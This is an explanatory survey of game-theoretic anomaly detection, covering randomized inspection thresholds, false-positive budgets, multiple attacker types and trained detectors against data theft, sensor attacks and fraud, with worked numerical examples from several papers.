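The limit of 3 GB holds only if R is right. A defender who does not know the harm may use a guess at the attacker's gain instead, and the guarantee then depends on the guess. The optimal detector lets an inspected event pass with probability V/R(f). If the event's true reward is R′(f), the attacker's expected payoff is

V × R′(f)/R(f).

Suppose the company assumed that a 5 GB upload was worth 5, but it is worth 8 to both sides. The thief's expected gain is then 3 × 8/5 = 4.8 instead of 3. A defender who knew the true reward could still only limit that gain to 4.29, so the mistake accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 increase.

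Mistakes about the rewards of uninspected events can be worse, since the thief then collects the whole true reward. If a 2 GB upload contains encryption keys worth 10, the thief gets 10 without risk. Correcting the mistake would still leave the thief expecting 8.1, because 7% of benign uploads are 2 GB and the best detector within the budget could inspect only 19% of uploads that size.

If the defender never underestimates a reward by more than a factor of k, the attacker's payoff is at most kV. This also covers uninspected events, since the defender believed they were worth V or less. If all the guesses are too low by the same factor, the detector is still optimal, because it depends only on the ratio V/R(f). A defender with a fixed budget therefore needs to know only the events' relative values. The bound still holds if the defender overestimates a reward, but the detector then wastes inspections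 on that event.

### A fixed penalty for getting caught

The game of Dritsoula and colleagues, in which a caught attacker keeps the reward but loses a fixed amount d, is not zero-sum. The attacker's expected payoff is

R(f) − d c(f).

The defender's payoff is the negative of this, minus a charge for false alarms:

−R(f) + d c(f) − K Σ P(f′) c(f′), with K = C(1 − q)/q.

Here C is the defender's loss from one false alarm and q is the probability that an event comes from an attacker. The defender gains d from catching an attacker because that prevents future attacks.

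The game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, so the defender's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, although the attacker's can vary. The immediate harm to the defender may also differ from R(f) without changing either side's strategy, because the harm has already happened when the defender catches the attacker and so cannot affect the choice of detector. In the model of Petrova and colleagues, the difference does matter because an inspection prevents the harm.

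The proof that thresholds on the reward suffice in this game, which leaves n + 1 of the 2^n possible detectors for n events, has three main steps:

1. In equilibrium, the defender never inspects an event that benign users produce and the attacker never sends. Dropping those inspections would save false alarms and let no attack through.
2. Among the events that benign users produce, a more rewarding one faces at least as high an inspection probability as a less rewarding one. If the attacker sends two events that both face some inspection, they must have the same expected payoff, so the more rewarding one must carry the greater risk.
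3. Inspection probabilities that never fall as the reward rises can always be produced by drawing a threshold at random, as in the upload game.

For any equilibrium, there is therefore another in which the defender uses only thresholds, while the attacker's strategy and both players' payoffs stay the same.

The same reasoning gives the threshold probabilities. Let r₁ < r₂ < … be the possible rewards. For the attacker to be indifferent between rᵢ₋₁ and rᵢ, the inspection probability must be (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/d higher at rᵢ, and this increase is the probability of drawing the threshold rᵢ. If the rewards are evenly spaced, all these thresholds are equally likely.

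The attacker's mixture has to leave the defender indifferent too. Inspecting a slightly larger share ε of event f catches a(f)ε more attacks, each worth d, and costs KP(f)ε in false alarms. The two balance when

a(f) = (K/d) P(f).

The attacker therefore copies the benign distribution, scaled up, over the more rewarding events. The defender would always inspect one of these events if the attacker sent it more often than this, and would never inspect it if the attacker sent it less often. Unlike in the upload game, the probabilities are not divided by R(f), because a catch is worth d whatever the attacker did. The probabilities of the least and most rewarding events in the attacker's range may depart from the formula so that the total is 1.

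### A hundred chances to attack

In the paper's main numerical example, a user can access a valuable server up to 100 times, and an attacker gains 1 from each access. A benign user's number of accesses follows a binomial distribution with mean 20. An attacker loses 120 if caught, the defender loses 140 for each false alarm, and one user in five is an attacker. K is then 4 × 140 = 560, so the attacker's probabilities are 560/120 = 4.67 times the benign ones.

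From the formulas, the defender draws each threshold from 24 to 100 accesses with probability 1/120 and flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time. The attacker expects 23 from any number of accesses between 23 and 100, and chooses among them as follows:

| Accesses | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benign users | 7.2% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
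| Probability for the attacker | 12% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 16% |
| Probability of being flagged | 0% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% or more |

This detector flags 0.45% of benign users and catches the attacker only about 2% of the time. It works almost entirely by deterrence, since without it the attacker would access the server 100 times. The defender sometimes draws thresholds of 90 or more, which almost no user ever reaches. Dritsoula and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive, but these thresholds help deter the heaviest attacks. If the defender flagged nobody whenever it drew a threshold above 60, an attacker could access the server 100 times, face a 31% chance of detection and expect a payoff of 63.

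Small errors in the defender's estimates often make no difference. In this example, the detector stays the same for any false-alarm cost from 115 to 158, or for any share of attackers from about 18% to 23%. In another experiment, by Dritsoula and colleagues, the attacker's payoff also stayed constant over a range of false-alarm costs and then jumped. These ranges are much narrower than a typical defender's uncertainty about how often attacks occur.

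If the penalty stays at 120, the attacker tends to make more accesses as the value of each one rises. If that value is high enough, the attacker makes all 100 even though detection is certain, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

### Where the fixed penalty does not fit

Besides the assumption that a caught attacker keeps the reward, Dritsoula and colleagues discuss the limits of the fixed penalty. The penalty is the same for every attack, and the defender gains exactly what the attacker loses. A fixed penalty is reasonable for a malicious app that loses its future advertising income, but a tax authority's fines usually depend on how much income the taxpayer hid. If the penalty varied, the most rewarding attack might no longer need the most inspection, and thresholds on the reward might no longer be enough. They think that ranking attacks by both reward and penalty could repair the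 result, but they did not prove it.

*Computing the Nash Equilibria of Intruder Classification Games*, an earlier paper by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, allows more flexible payoffs. A defender must distinguish a spy, who wants to attack a file server, from a spammer, who mostly attacks a mail server and hits the file server by accident. The spy's payoffs when caught and when missed can both vary with the number of attacks. But the defender can only use thresholds on that number, so the game cannot show whether other detectors would do better.

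In both games, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs.

### Several kinds of attacker

In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the attacker has one of m types, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. Type i gains Rᵢ(f) if event f passes and loses Dᵢ(f) if the defender flags it, where Rᵢ and Dᵢ can be any functions of the event. This is a Bayesian game, meaning that a player assigns probabilities to facts about the opponent that it cannot observe. In equilibrium, each type best responds to the detector, and the detector is the defender's best response on average over the types.

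For each type, the defender chooses a number Gᵢ, the most that an attacker of that type should be able to expect. The detector that enforces these limits with the fewest false alarms is

c(f) = max(0, the largest value of (Rᵢ(f) − Gᵢ)/(Rᵢ(f) + Dᵢ(f)) over all types i).

With one type and no penalty, the formula reduces to the upload formula 1 − V/R(f). If the attacker keeps the reward but loses d when caught, it becomes (R(f) − G)/d, which gives the thresholds in the 100-attack example. The formula has m unknowns, regardless of the number of events.

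The types' probabilities can matter a great deal. Suppose some thieves value uploads by size and others want only the design archive, worth 8 to them and to the company. With a budget of 1.5%, the defender who minimises the average loss chooses between two detectors, and a third ignores the probabilities:

| Detector | 5 GB inspected | 10 GB inspected | Archive thief expects | Size thief expects |
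|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if fewer than 71% are archive thieves | 40% | 70% | 4.8 | 3 |
| Best if more than 71% are archive thieves | 75% | 0% | 2 | 10 |
| Lowest payoff for the more successful thief | 46% | 57% | 4.29 | 4.29 |

A defender who believes that 80% of thieves want the archive leaves 10 GB uploads unguarded, so the rarer type of thief benefits from being rare. Roussillon and Loiseau found a similar effect in a game with two types of attacker, one preferring high values of a feature and the other low values. When they cut the probability of one type from 50% to 5%, that type could use more rewarding attacks, while the other had to use less rewarding ones.

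A defender who does not trust the probabilities can assign each event the highest reward that any type would get from it and solve the ordinary zero-sum game, which gives the third detector. The list of types still has to be complete, because if a thief wants something it leaves out, the defender must guess the reward again.

### Learning the detector from records

Because only m numbers are unknown, the defender can learn the detector from relatively few records. In Roussillon and Loiseau's method, the defender collects events labelled as benign or as a known type of attack, then finds the limits Gᵢ that would have worked best on those events against attackers who best respond. The defender must know the rewards, penalties and false-alarm costs, but does not need to estimate the benign distribution or the share of attacks separately. They proved that the chance of missing the exact optimum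 falls exponentially as the number of records grows, though they could not give the rate in general.

In tests on random games with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow 524,288 different events, the method never found the exact optimum, but the loss was close to the lowest possible after 100 records.

Learning is easier here when attackers are strategic. If attackers did not adapt, the best detector could be any of the 2^n rules for flagging events, depending on the habits of attackers and users. Attackers who best respond are predictable once the defender knows what they want. For given limits Gᵢ, the defender needs only detectors that apply a cut-off to a single score, the inspection probability in the formula above.

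Roussillon and Loiseau also applied the method to 284,807 credit card transactions that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated thief who gains the amount of the transaction if it passes and nothing otherwise. Blocking a valid transaction costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. The optimal G is set so that a share q/((1 − q)ℓ) of valid transactions exceed it. For ℓ = 0.006, the share is about 29%, and the bank blocks a €700 transaction about 90% of the time. For ℓ = 0.074, the share is about 2.3%, and the bank blocks the same transaction about 10% of the time. The researchers present this as an illustration. It uses only one of the 30 features and a single type of thief, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would do against real fraudsters.

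A defender without past records can learn while the detector is running. After an attack by type i, the defender lowers Gᵢ a little, so that the detector inspects more. After a benign event that the detector might have flagged, the defender raises the limit that made the event suspicious. Each adjustment is smaller than the last. Roussillon and Loiseau measure the result by its regret, which is the total loss beyond that of the best fixed detector chosen in hindsight. The regret grows at most with the square root of the number of events inspected, so the average regret per event shrinks towards zero. This bound does not depend on the number of possible events, whereas adjusting every inspection probability separately gives a bound with a term that doubles with each extra yes-or-no feature.

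The online method assumes that the defender always finds out whether an event was an attack, and which type of attacker was behind it, even if the detector let it pass. A bank often finds out, because customers complain about payments they did not make. A company whose files leak through a Dropbox folder may never find out. Its limits would then drift upwards, because it would learn only about its false alarms.

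### Unknown targets in a water system

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) models an attacker who falsifies an industrial plant's sensor readings to damage part of the plant, when the operator doesn't know which part. A detector compares each reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The operator draws the threshold at random from a fixed list at the start of each period. The attacker knows everything except the draw and gets nothing if the alarm sounds. The attacker's type is the part it wants to damage, and the operator takes the types and their probabilities from a risk assessment.

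Using the highest threshold instead of the next one down reduces the operator's losses from false alarms. The operator should randomise if and only if the strongest attack that passes the highest threshold would do at least as much expected damage as this saves. Otherwise the operator should always use the highest threshold. With one type of attacker, an attack worth R > V passes with probability V/R, as in the upload game. Umsonst and colleagues also give a linear program for several types.

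They simulated a system of four water tanks, in which each type of attacker wants to disturb the level in one tank and a further type does nothing. The operator could choose among six thresholds, from one false alarm every five seconds to one every six days:

| Average time between false alarms | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 8 minutes | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tank equally likely to be the target | 0% | 0% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
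| Two of the tanks 49% likely each | 0% | 33% | 17% | 10% | 7% | 33% |

The first row of probabilities was the same whether an attack was certain or had only a 40% chance of happening. The operator also did no worse for not knowing the target. Raising the threshold increases the possible damage in the same proportion for every tank, so the same mixture works against every type. The probabilities of the types affect only how low the lowest threshold should be. The thieves in the upload example are harder to defend against because they disagree about which upload is worth most.

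Umsonst and colleagues chose the costs for illustration. The second row would be hard to use in practice, because for a third of all periods the operators would get a false alarm every 50 seconds, far more than they could investigate.

### What planning for the worst case costs

Defenders can also be too pessimistic about what an attacker knows. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) tested this pessimism with learning programs on a simulated network of 50 computers. The attacker spreads ransomware and wins by controlling more than 80% of the network. The defender sees alerts, some of them false, and can scan computers, make them harder to attack or restore them to a clean state. Restoring carries the largest penalty.

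Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker who saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and another against an attacker who saw everything the defender saw. Training lasted 3,000 rounds, and each defender then played 500 rounds against each kind of attacker. The defender trained for the worst case, the better-informed attacker, did worse on average. It did especially badly against the less-informed attacker, which is more like a real intruder. It spent 42% of its actions on restoring computers, compared with 33% for the other defender, and fewer on making them harder to attack. Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training.

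Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating attackers makes a defender overreact to false alarms. Their experiment gives weaker evidence against maximin detectors, for two reasons. First, its defenders learned by trial and error, and the pessimistic one got stuck limiting its losses instead of trying to win. Training it for up to 10,000 rounds made it worse, so it had probably not found the best strategy even for the worst case. Second, false alarms had no cap. With a fixed budget φ, a pessimistic defender cannot raise more false alarms than an optimistic one, and can only raise the same number on the wrong events.

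Defenders can also do worse than expected if they underestimate what the attacker knows. In another experiment by Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender began to use a second feature, the share of a user's connection attempts that fail, which tends to be high for intruders who scan a network. The defender gained a lot until the attacker learned of the change. Once both sides knew and adapted, the second feature still helped, but much less than at first. A defender deciding whether to pay for a new sensor should therefore base the decision on the smaller gain, unless the sensor is likely to stay secret.

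Misjudging the attacker's budget mattered less, changing the defender's loss by less than 10% in the fraud-detection tests of Tong and colleagues. Their method, which plans for an attacker who adapts, also did only modestly worse than a rival method against a simple greedy attacker who does not. The rival did 8% better when the defender had a small budget and 13% better when it had a large one.

When a defender faces both kinds of attacker, Dritsoula and colleagues suggest looking first for those who follow a fixed pattern, such as an automated script, and using the equilibrium detector for the rest. Roussillon and Loiseau point out that their model can include fixed-pattern attackers directly. If a script often sends a certain event, flagging that event catches some attacks as well as raising false alarms, so the defender can subtract the expected benefit of those catches from its false-alarm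 cost and solve the game as before.

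## Attacks mixed with ordinary activity

The thief in the Dropbox example uploads through the owner's own folder, so the monitoring system records a single total for both of them. A total of 3 GB may come from the thief, the owner or both. Petrova and colleagues describe such cases with an observation function T. If the attacker chooses event f, the defender observes o with probability T(o | f) and inspects it with probability c(o). The attacker's expected payoff is then

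u(c, f) = R(f) Σ T(o | f) (1 − c(o)),

summed over everything the defender might observe. If the defender always sees exactly f, this is the familiar (1 − c(f)) R(f). If the defender sees the sum of the attacker's event and a benign event drawn from P, then T(o | f) = P(o − f).

### One total, several possible thefts

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the owner uploads nothing in 60% of hours, 1 GB in 30%, 2 GB in 8% and 3 GB in 2%. The thief can add 1, 2 or 3 GB and gains that many gigabytes if nobody inspects the total. The false-positive budget is 2%. The owner alone never uploads more than 3 GB, so the defender can flag every total above 3 GB without any false positives.

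The closed-form solution, c = 1 − V/R, needs the reward behind each observation. A defender who sees 3 GB does not know whether the thief has gained 1, 2 or 3 GB, or whether there is a thief at all. One way out is to treat the whole total as stolen. The formula then gives V = 1.71, and the defender inspects 14% of 2 GB totals, 43% of 3 GB totals and a larger share of the totals above that. The table compares this detector with two simple cut-offs:

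| Detector | False-positive rate | Payoff from 1 GB | Payoff from 2 GB | Payoff from 3 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags totals above 3 GB | 0% | 0.98 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Closed form applied to the total | 2% | 0.91 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Flags totals of 3 GB or more | 2% | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0 |

The closed form keeps the thief below 1.71, because the total is never smaller than the thief's part of it. But the cut-off at 3 GB limits the thief to 1.20 with the same budget. No detector with that budget can do better, because a thief who always sends 2 GB gets at least 1.20. Against this thief, each percentage point of false positives reduces the take by 0.30 GB if the defender uses it on 3 GB totals and by 0.15 GB if the defender uses it on 2 GB totals.

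The formula goes wrong because it sets each inspection probability as if only one theft could produce each observation. Here a 3 GB total can come from any of the three thefts, so flagging it reduces all three payoffs. The formula also uses more than half of the budget on 2 GB totals because it doesn't account for how common they are.

Neither player has to randomise in this example. The thief always sends 2 GB, the defender always flags totals of 3 GB or more, and neither gains by switching. The owner's irregular uploads already make it uncertain whether the detector will flag the theft.

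The thief also does worse by hiding among the owner's uploads. If the thief could stop those uploads and send files alone, the defender would see the thief's event exactly and the value of the game would be 1.71. When the owner's uploads are added to the thief's, the value is 1.20.

Ordinary activity hides an attack better when the detector measures a share or an average. Suppose an intruder scanning a network makes 50 connection attempts, of which 40 fail. The failure rate is 80%, which is easy to spot. If the computer's owner makes 150 successful connections in the same period, the rate falls to 20%. Because ordinary activity can make the attack look more harmless than it would alone, the closed form no longer gives even a safe limit for such detectors.

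### The linear program grows

The linear program for visible attacks needs only one change. Each payoff constraint now has to average over the observations that the attack can produce:

minimise V

subject to R(f) Σ T(o | f) (1 − c(o)) ≤ V for every event f,

Σ P(o) c(o) ≤ φ,

0 ≤ c(o) ≤ 1 for every observation o.

The program is still linear, since T, R and P are fixed numbers.

A grid with d steps for each of n features has dⁿ cells, so the program has dⁿ inspection probabilities and dⁿ payoff constraints. Each payoff constraint contains a single inspection probability when attacks are visible, but may contain all of them when attacks are mixed with benign activity. In the mixed case, the program can therefore have up to dⁿ × dⁿ coefficients. At 100 steps per feature, this is 10,000 for one feature, 100 million for two and a trillion for three.

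The coarser grids that Petrova and colleagues used kept the program small:

| Features | Steps per feature | Cells | Possible coefficients | Linear program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1 seconds | 54 minutes |
| 2 | 80 | 6,400 | 41 million | 6 seconds | 62 minutes |
| 3 | 12 | 1,728 | 3 million | 4 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 0.4 million | 7 minutes | 99 minutes |
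| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 1 million | 31 minutes | 99 minutes |

The running time kept rising even where the program shrank. Petrova and colleagues attribute this to smoothing the benign data, which requires estimating a probability for every cell and gets slower with each added feature.

### Training a network against the current best attack

Their alternative avoids the grid by using a neural network as the detector. The network takes an observation and returns an inspection probability between 0 and 1. They call the training method Exploitability Descent for Adversarial Anomaly Detection, or EDA. It starts from a random network and a price λ = 1 on false positives, then repeats four steps:

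1. Estimate the attacker's best response to the current network. The program draws 256 random events per feature, improves each one by small changes that raise the attacker's payoff, and keeps the best.
2. Measure the network's false-positive rate on benign data.
3. Adjust the network's weights slightly, so that it flags the observations produced by this attack more often and benign events less often. The size of λ determines how much the second aim counts.
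4. Raise λ if the false-positive rate is above φ and lower it if the rate is below φ, but never below zero.

In the third step, the program reduces the loss

−Σ T(o | f) log c(o) + λ (false-positive rate − φ).

The reward R(f) drops out because it is constant once the program has fixed the attack, so the only way to lower the attacker's payoff is to flag the attack more often. The reward still matters in the first step, where it determines which attack the network trains against next.

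The logarithm is there for a practical reason. The last layer of the network squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, and near the ends of that range the output hardly responds to changes in the weights, so training can stall. Taking the logarithm of c(o) partly prevents this. But the attacker's payoff depends on the average inspection probability, and the average of the logarithms is a different quantity. Petrova and colleagues justify the change with Jensen's inequality, by which

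−log Σ T(o | f) c(o) ≤ −Σ T(o | f) log c(o).

Lowering the right side therefore lowers an upper bound on the left side, but the detector with the lowest bound is not necessarily the best one.

In the 3 GB example, the best detector against a 2 GB theft always flags 3 GB totals and never flags 2 GB totals. The loss rules this detector out because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The detector with the lowest loss flags 17% of 2 GB totals and 33% of 3 GB totals. Sending 2 GB is still the thief's best response to it, so training can settle there, with an exploitability of 1.40 instead of 1.20. When the defender sees the attack exactly, each attack produces only one observation, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The shortcut can therefore lead to a worse detector only in the mixed case, for which Petrova and colleagues had no exact solution to compare with.

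The networks were small by current standards. They had three hidden layers, with 34, 34 and 18 units for one feature and 72, 72 and 56 units for 20 features. If the false-positive rate stayed near 0% or 100% for 500 iterations, the program restarted with smaller adjustments.

### Why a mixture of two networks meets the budget

Training does not settle on one network. In a typical run on the DNS data, the attacker's best payoff came close to its final level within 250 iterations, then kept fluctuating inversely with the false-positive rate, since a network that flags more is harder to exploit. Few of the networks produced during training had a false-positive rate of exactly φ. Discarding those above the budget would lose some of the least exploitable networks.

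The program therefore picks two networks, c₁ and c₂, and for each event uses the first with probability μ and the second otherwise. This is the same as a single detector with inspection probabilities

c(o) = μ c₁(o) + (1 − μ) c₂(o).

Its false-positive rate follows directly:

Σ P(o) c(o) = μ Σ P(o) c₁(o) + (1 − μ) Σ P(o) c₂(o).

For the exploitability, take any attack f. The payoff is linear in the inspection probabilities, so

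u(c, f) = μ u(c₁, f) + (1 − μ) u(c₂, f).

For every f, the first payoff on the right is at most the exploitability of c₁, and the second is at most the exploitability of c₂. Taking f to be the attacker's best response to the mixture shows that the exploitability of the mixture is at most the weighted average of the two exploitabilities.

A mixture of two detectors often has a lower exploitability than the weighted average of their exploitabilities, because the attacker has to choose one attack against both. In the 3 GB example, a detector that flags only totals above 3 GB has a false-positive rate of 0% and an exploitability of 1.80. One that flags totals of 2 GB or more has a false-positive rate of 10% and an exploitability of 0.60. Using the second for a fifth of all events meets the 2% budget. The weighted average is then 1.56, but the mixture's exploitability is 1.44. The thief's best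 response to the first detector is to send 1 GB, but sending 2 GB or 3 GB works better against the mixture.

A thief who learned before each theft which of the two networks was in use would get the weighted average. The limit of 1.56 therefore holds even if the random choice of network leaks, but the inspection decisions must still be unpredictable.

Petrova and colleagues choose the pair of networks and the mixing weight that give the lowest weighted average exploitability within the false-positive budget φ. A third network could not lower that average. On a graph of exploitability against false-positive rate, the averages for all mixtures fill the polygon around the networks' points, and the polygon's lower edge at φ is a line between two of those points. But a pair with a slightly higher average may have a lower actual exploitability, and this rule would miss it.

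### Tests on artificial data

Petrova and colleagues first tested both methods on artificial benign events with a budget of 5%. Each feature followed a normal distribution, with a mean drawn at random between 1.6 and 8.4 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.25. The reward was the sum of the features. Each dataset held 1,000 events per feature. They used half the events for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final test.

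For visible attacks, the network came closer to the closed-form solution than the linear program did. For mixed attacks, Petrova and colleagues could compare the two methods only with each other. The results were similar with one or two features, but with more features the attacker gained much less against the network than against the linear program. They attribute this difference to the coarse grid and the smoothing of the benign data.

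The false-positive rates on events outside the training data also differ:

| Features | Linear program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.27 ± 1.12% | 5.19 ± 0.68% |
| 2 | 4.51 ± 1.22% | 4.76 ± 0.91% |
| 3 | 6.69 ± 2.31% | 5.54 ± 0.61% |
| 4 | 4.24 ± 1.71% | 5.06 ± 0.49% |
| 5 | 4.72 ± 5.62% | 4.91 ± 0.41% |
| 10 | did not finish | 5.09 ± 0.28% |

With five features, the linear program's average false-positive rate looks acceptable, but the rates varied so much between runs that some must have been far above 5%. The network's rates stayed within about a percentage point of the 5% budget but exceeded it about half the time, so a defender with a strict limit would have to train for a slightly lower φ.

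The exploitability figures are probably too low, because the tests could not search every possible attack. In the final tests, the researchers drew 2,000 random events per feature and took the one with the highest payoff for the attacker, without refining it further. With 20 features, that is 40,000 events, fewer than a grid with two values per feature would contain. This biases the comparison in favor of the network. Against the closed form, every event worth more than V has the same expected payoff, so almost any sample finds the true maximum, whereas a network can have small gaps between samples that the search misses.

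A better search for the attacker's best responses would be slow. With three or more features, the search already took more than 93% of the training time, and a run with 20 features lasted more than 14 hours. Petrova and colleagues expected that graphics processors or a search designed for the problem would speed this up considerably.

### Stolen data in DNS queries

The test on real data used 20,000 anonymised DNS queries. A thief can hide data in such queries by splitting it into pieces and writing each piece into the requested address, in front of a domain that the thief controls. The researchers grouped the queries for each domain into 20-second periods and described each group by three features. As before, the thief's reward was total length times total entropy.

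They compared their network with four standard anomaly detectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) flags events that depart from the main patterns in the benign data, and an isolation forest flags events that a few random splits are enough to separate from the rest. The other two use the distance to neighbouring events and the distance to large clusters. The last column of the table is the payoff divided by the reward:

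| Detector | Thief's best payoff | Reward if that attack passes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 58.75 | 146.69 | 40% |
| PCA | 85.83 | 167.17 | 51% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 46% |
| Clusters | 131.00 | 231.61 | 57% |

A thief who knows the detector gains 46% more against PCA than against the network. The isolation forest stops the thief's chosen attack as often as the network does, but the attack chosen against the forest is worth almost 50% more. The network's advantage over the forest comes entirely from making large thefts unattractive, which a detector trained only to find unusual events isn't trained to do.

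The estimate of 58.75 is more reliable than estimates for many features. It comes from the best of 30,000 random attacks, and the researchers repeated the search 10,000 times with results between 58.37 and 58.75. Together the searches tried 300 million attacks on only three features, about as many as a grid with 670 steps per feature. They could all have missed the same gap, but any such gap was either very narrow or not much more profitable than the best attack found.

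The reward is a weaker point because it exaggerates large thefts. A thief who sends twice as many queries of the same kind steals twice as much data, but the reward quadruples because both the total length and the total entropy double. The network therefore learned to guard against large thefts more than their true value warrants. A better measure of stolen data could change the ranking of the detectors.

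The comparison also leaves out the linear program, which could handle three features in a few minutes. None of the four competing methods used the thief's reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a detector should account for the reward, but it does not show that this requires a neural network.

### Thieves who know, learn or replace the normal traffic

Petrova and colleagues assume that the attacker knows P and cannot change it. In the Google Drive study, Durkota and colleagues vary both assumptions. An insider, such as an employee, knows how much the computer normally uploads. An outsider who has broken into the computer does not, but can observe its uploads. Either may add stolen data to the normal uploads or replace those uploads with stolen data.

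The defender sorts computers into groups with similar habits and draws a threshold for each. If a computer's uploads in a six-hour window exceed the threshold, the defender inspects the computer and the theft ends. The thief keeps any data taken before then. Each later window counts for 10% less than the one before, to allow for the risk that the computer goes offline or the data loses its value.

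Suppose the thief sends an amount s in every window and the total stays below the threshold with probability p each time. The thief then expects

s p + 0.9 s p² + 0.9² s p³ + … = s p / (1 − 0.9 p).

If the thief replaces the normal uploads and stays below the threshold, p is 1 and the sum is 10s. If the thief adds stolen data to the normal uploads, the owner's own uploads will sometimes push the total over the threshold. At p = 0.9 the sum is 4.7s, so a 10% risk of detection in each window reduces the data stolen by more than half.

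The researchers solved the insider's game with a linear program. It has a constraint for each group and each amount, plus one that limits the average false-positive rate over all groups to 1%. With the Google Drive users sorted into seven groups, the thief could expect to steal the following amounts:

| Defence | Insider who replaces uploads | Insider who adds to them |
|---|---|---|
| Best random thresholds for each group | 23.7 MB | 3.6 MB |
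| Best fixed threshold for each group | 33.6 MB | 5.0 MB |
| A 1% false-positive rate in every group | 65.3 MB | 12.3 MB |
| Best random thresholds without groups | 63.3 MB | 13.0 MB |

The thief gains more by replacing the normal traffic than the defender loses from any mistake in the table. Durkota and colleagues therefore suggest checking that the expected traffic is still there, for instance by scheduling fake transfers and looking for gaps. The thief would then have to let the normal uploads continue.

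Giving every group the same false-positive rate sets very high thresholds for the heaviest users, so the thief steals from them. If the thief adds to normal uploads, the best thresholds for the most active users are lower than under equal rates, and the defender offsets the extra false alarms with higher thresholds for other users. The defender doesn't need to randomise for a user whose uploads hardly vary, because any theft will exceed a fixed threshold set at the usual amount.

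A defender may also prepare for the wrong kind of thief:

| Thresholds designed for | Against an insider who replaces | Against an insider who adds |
|---|---|---|
| An insider who replaces uploads | 23.7 MB | 5.9 MB |
| An insider who adds to uploads | 26.6 MB | 3.6 MB |

Each mistake costs the defender between 2 and 3 MB, so the choice depends mostly on which kind of thief is more likely.

The outsider's game is harder to solve because a sensible outsider starts small and watches. Each window of normal activity gives the outsider evidence about which group the computer belongs to, and so about its likely threshold. Durkota and colleagues modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker who acts while still learning about the situation. Their algorithm alternates between improving the outsider's plan and choosing new thresholds, and stops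 when the thresholds are within 20% of the best possible.

In the solution for outsiders who add stolen data to a user's normal uploads, the thief first sends about 1 MB per window, then sends more as it becomes clearer which group the user belongs to. Because the thief starts low, the defender often sets the thresholds for the two least active groups, which contain 31% of users, at about 1 MB. On those computers the defender almost always catches the thief in the first window. The thresholds for two of the busier groups are higher because the thief sends larger amounts there only later, when the data counts for less.

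Durkota and colleagues estimate that not knowing the normal traffic reduces the amount a thief can steal by 7% to 12%, but their algorithm is hardly precise enough to support this estimate. Against random thresholds, an outsider, who does not know the normal traffic, steals between 18.7 and 24.8 MB by replacing uploads. That range includes the 23.7 MB stolen by an insider, who does know it. The linear program for insiders takes under a second, while the algorithm for outsiders can take up to two hours. But if a company uses thresholds designed for insiders, the algorithm's upper estimates show an outsider who replaces normal uploads stealing about 24% more than under thresholds designed for outsiders, and one who adds to them stealing about 45% more. If the company also wrongly assumes that the thief replaces normal uploads, an outsider who adds to them can steal up to 8.3 MB, compared with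 at most 3.4 MB under thresholds designed for that attacker.

Caulfield's model also adds the stolen data to ordinary traffic, and it shows why a thief cannot eliminate the risk of detection by stealing slowly. Suppose a connection carries 10 units of data per period on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and raises an alert at 10.5. A thief who adds 0.5 units per period has a 50% chance of detection each time, and one who adds 0.1 has a chance of about 5%. But ordinary traffic alone exceeds 10.5 in 2.3% of periods, and the resulting inspection would find even a thief who sent almost nothing. A thief who spreads the theft over more periods faces more of these accidental alerts.

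In Caulfield's equilibria, the thief chooses a rate of transfer rather than a duration. When there is more data to steal, the thief takes up to 350 periods instead of 40 or 50, but keeps the rate about the same and gains hardly any more.

### Detectors trained since 2025

Several later projects train a detector against an attacker who also learns. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) studies attackers who feed false delays to navigation apps. In one real case, a person pulled a cart full of phones along a street, and the app took it for a traffic jam. The defender sees only the reported travel times, each the sum of the true time and the false delay. Drivers who believe the reports change their routes and cause real jams elsewhere, so the attack also changes the ordinary traffic that hides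 it.

Their method is the double-oracle algorithm, but it uses a learning program instead of an exact search to find best responses. It starts with an attacker and a defender who both do nothing, and it ends with a random mixture of trained detectors, as in the method of Petrova and colleagues.

On a model of the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the attacker could raise total travel time by 38% despite the trained defence, compared with 35% and 24% on two artificial networks. The trained defence beat the best alternative by 14% in Sioux Falls and by 4% and 34% on the artificial networks. The 38% is the damage done by the best attacker the learning program found, so it has the same weakness as a sampled best response.

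Eghtesad and colleagues penalize the defender by a fixed amount for each false alarm instead of setting a budget. A road authority that could tolerate one false alarm a month would have to try different penalties until the trained detector met that limit. Like Dritsoula and colleagues, they argue that the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one because the attacker cannot influence the false-alarm penalty. Their training program, however, counts an alarm as false only if no attack is under way at that moment, so an attacker can reduce the penalty to zero by interfering all the time. In the model of Petrova and colleagues, by contrast, the false-positive rate depends only on benign events and the detector.

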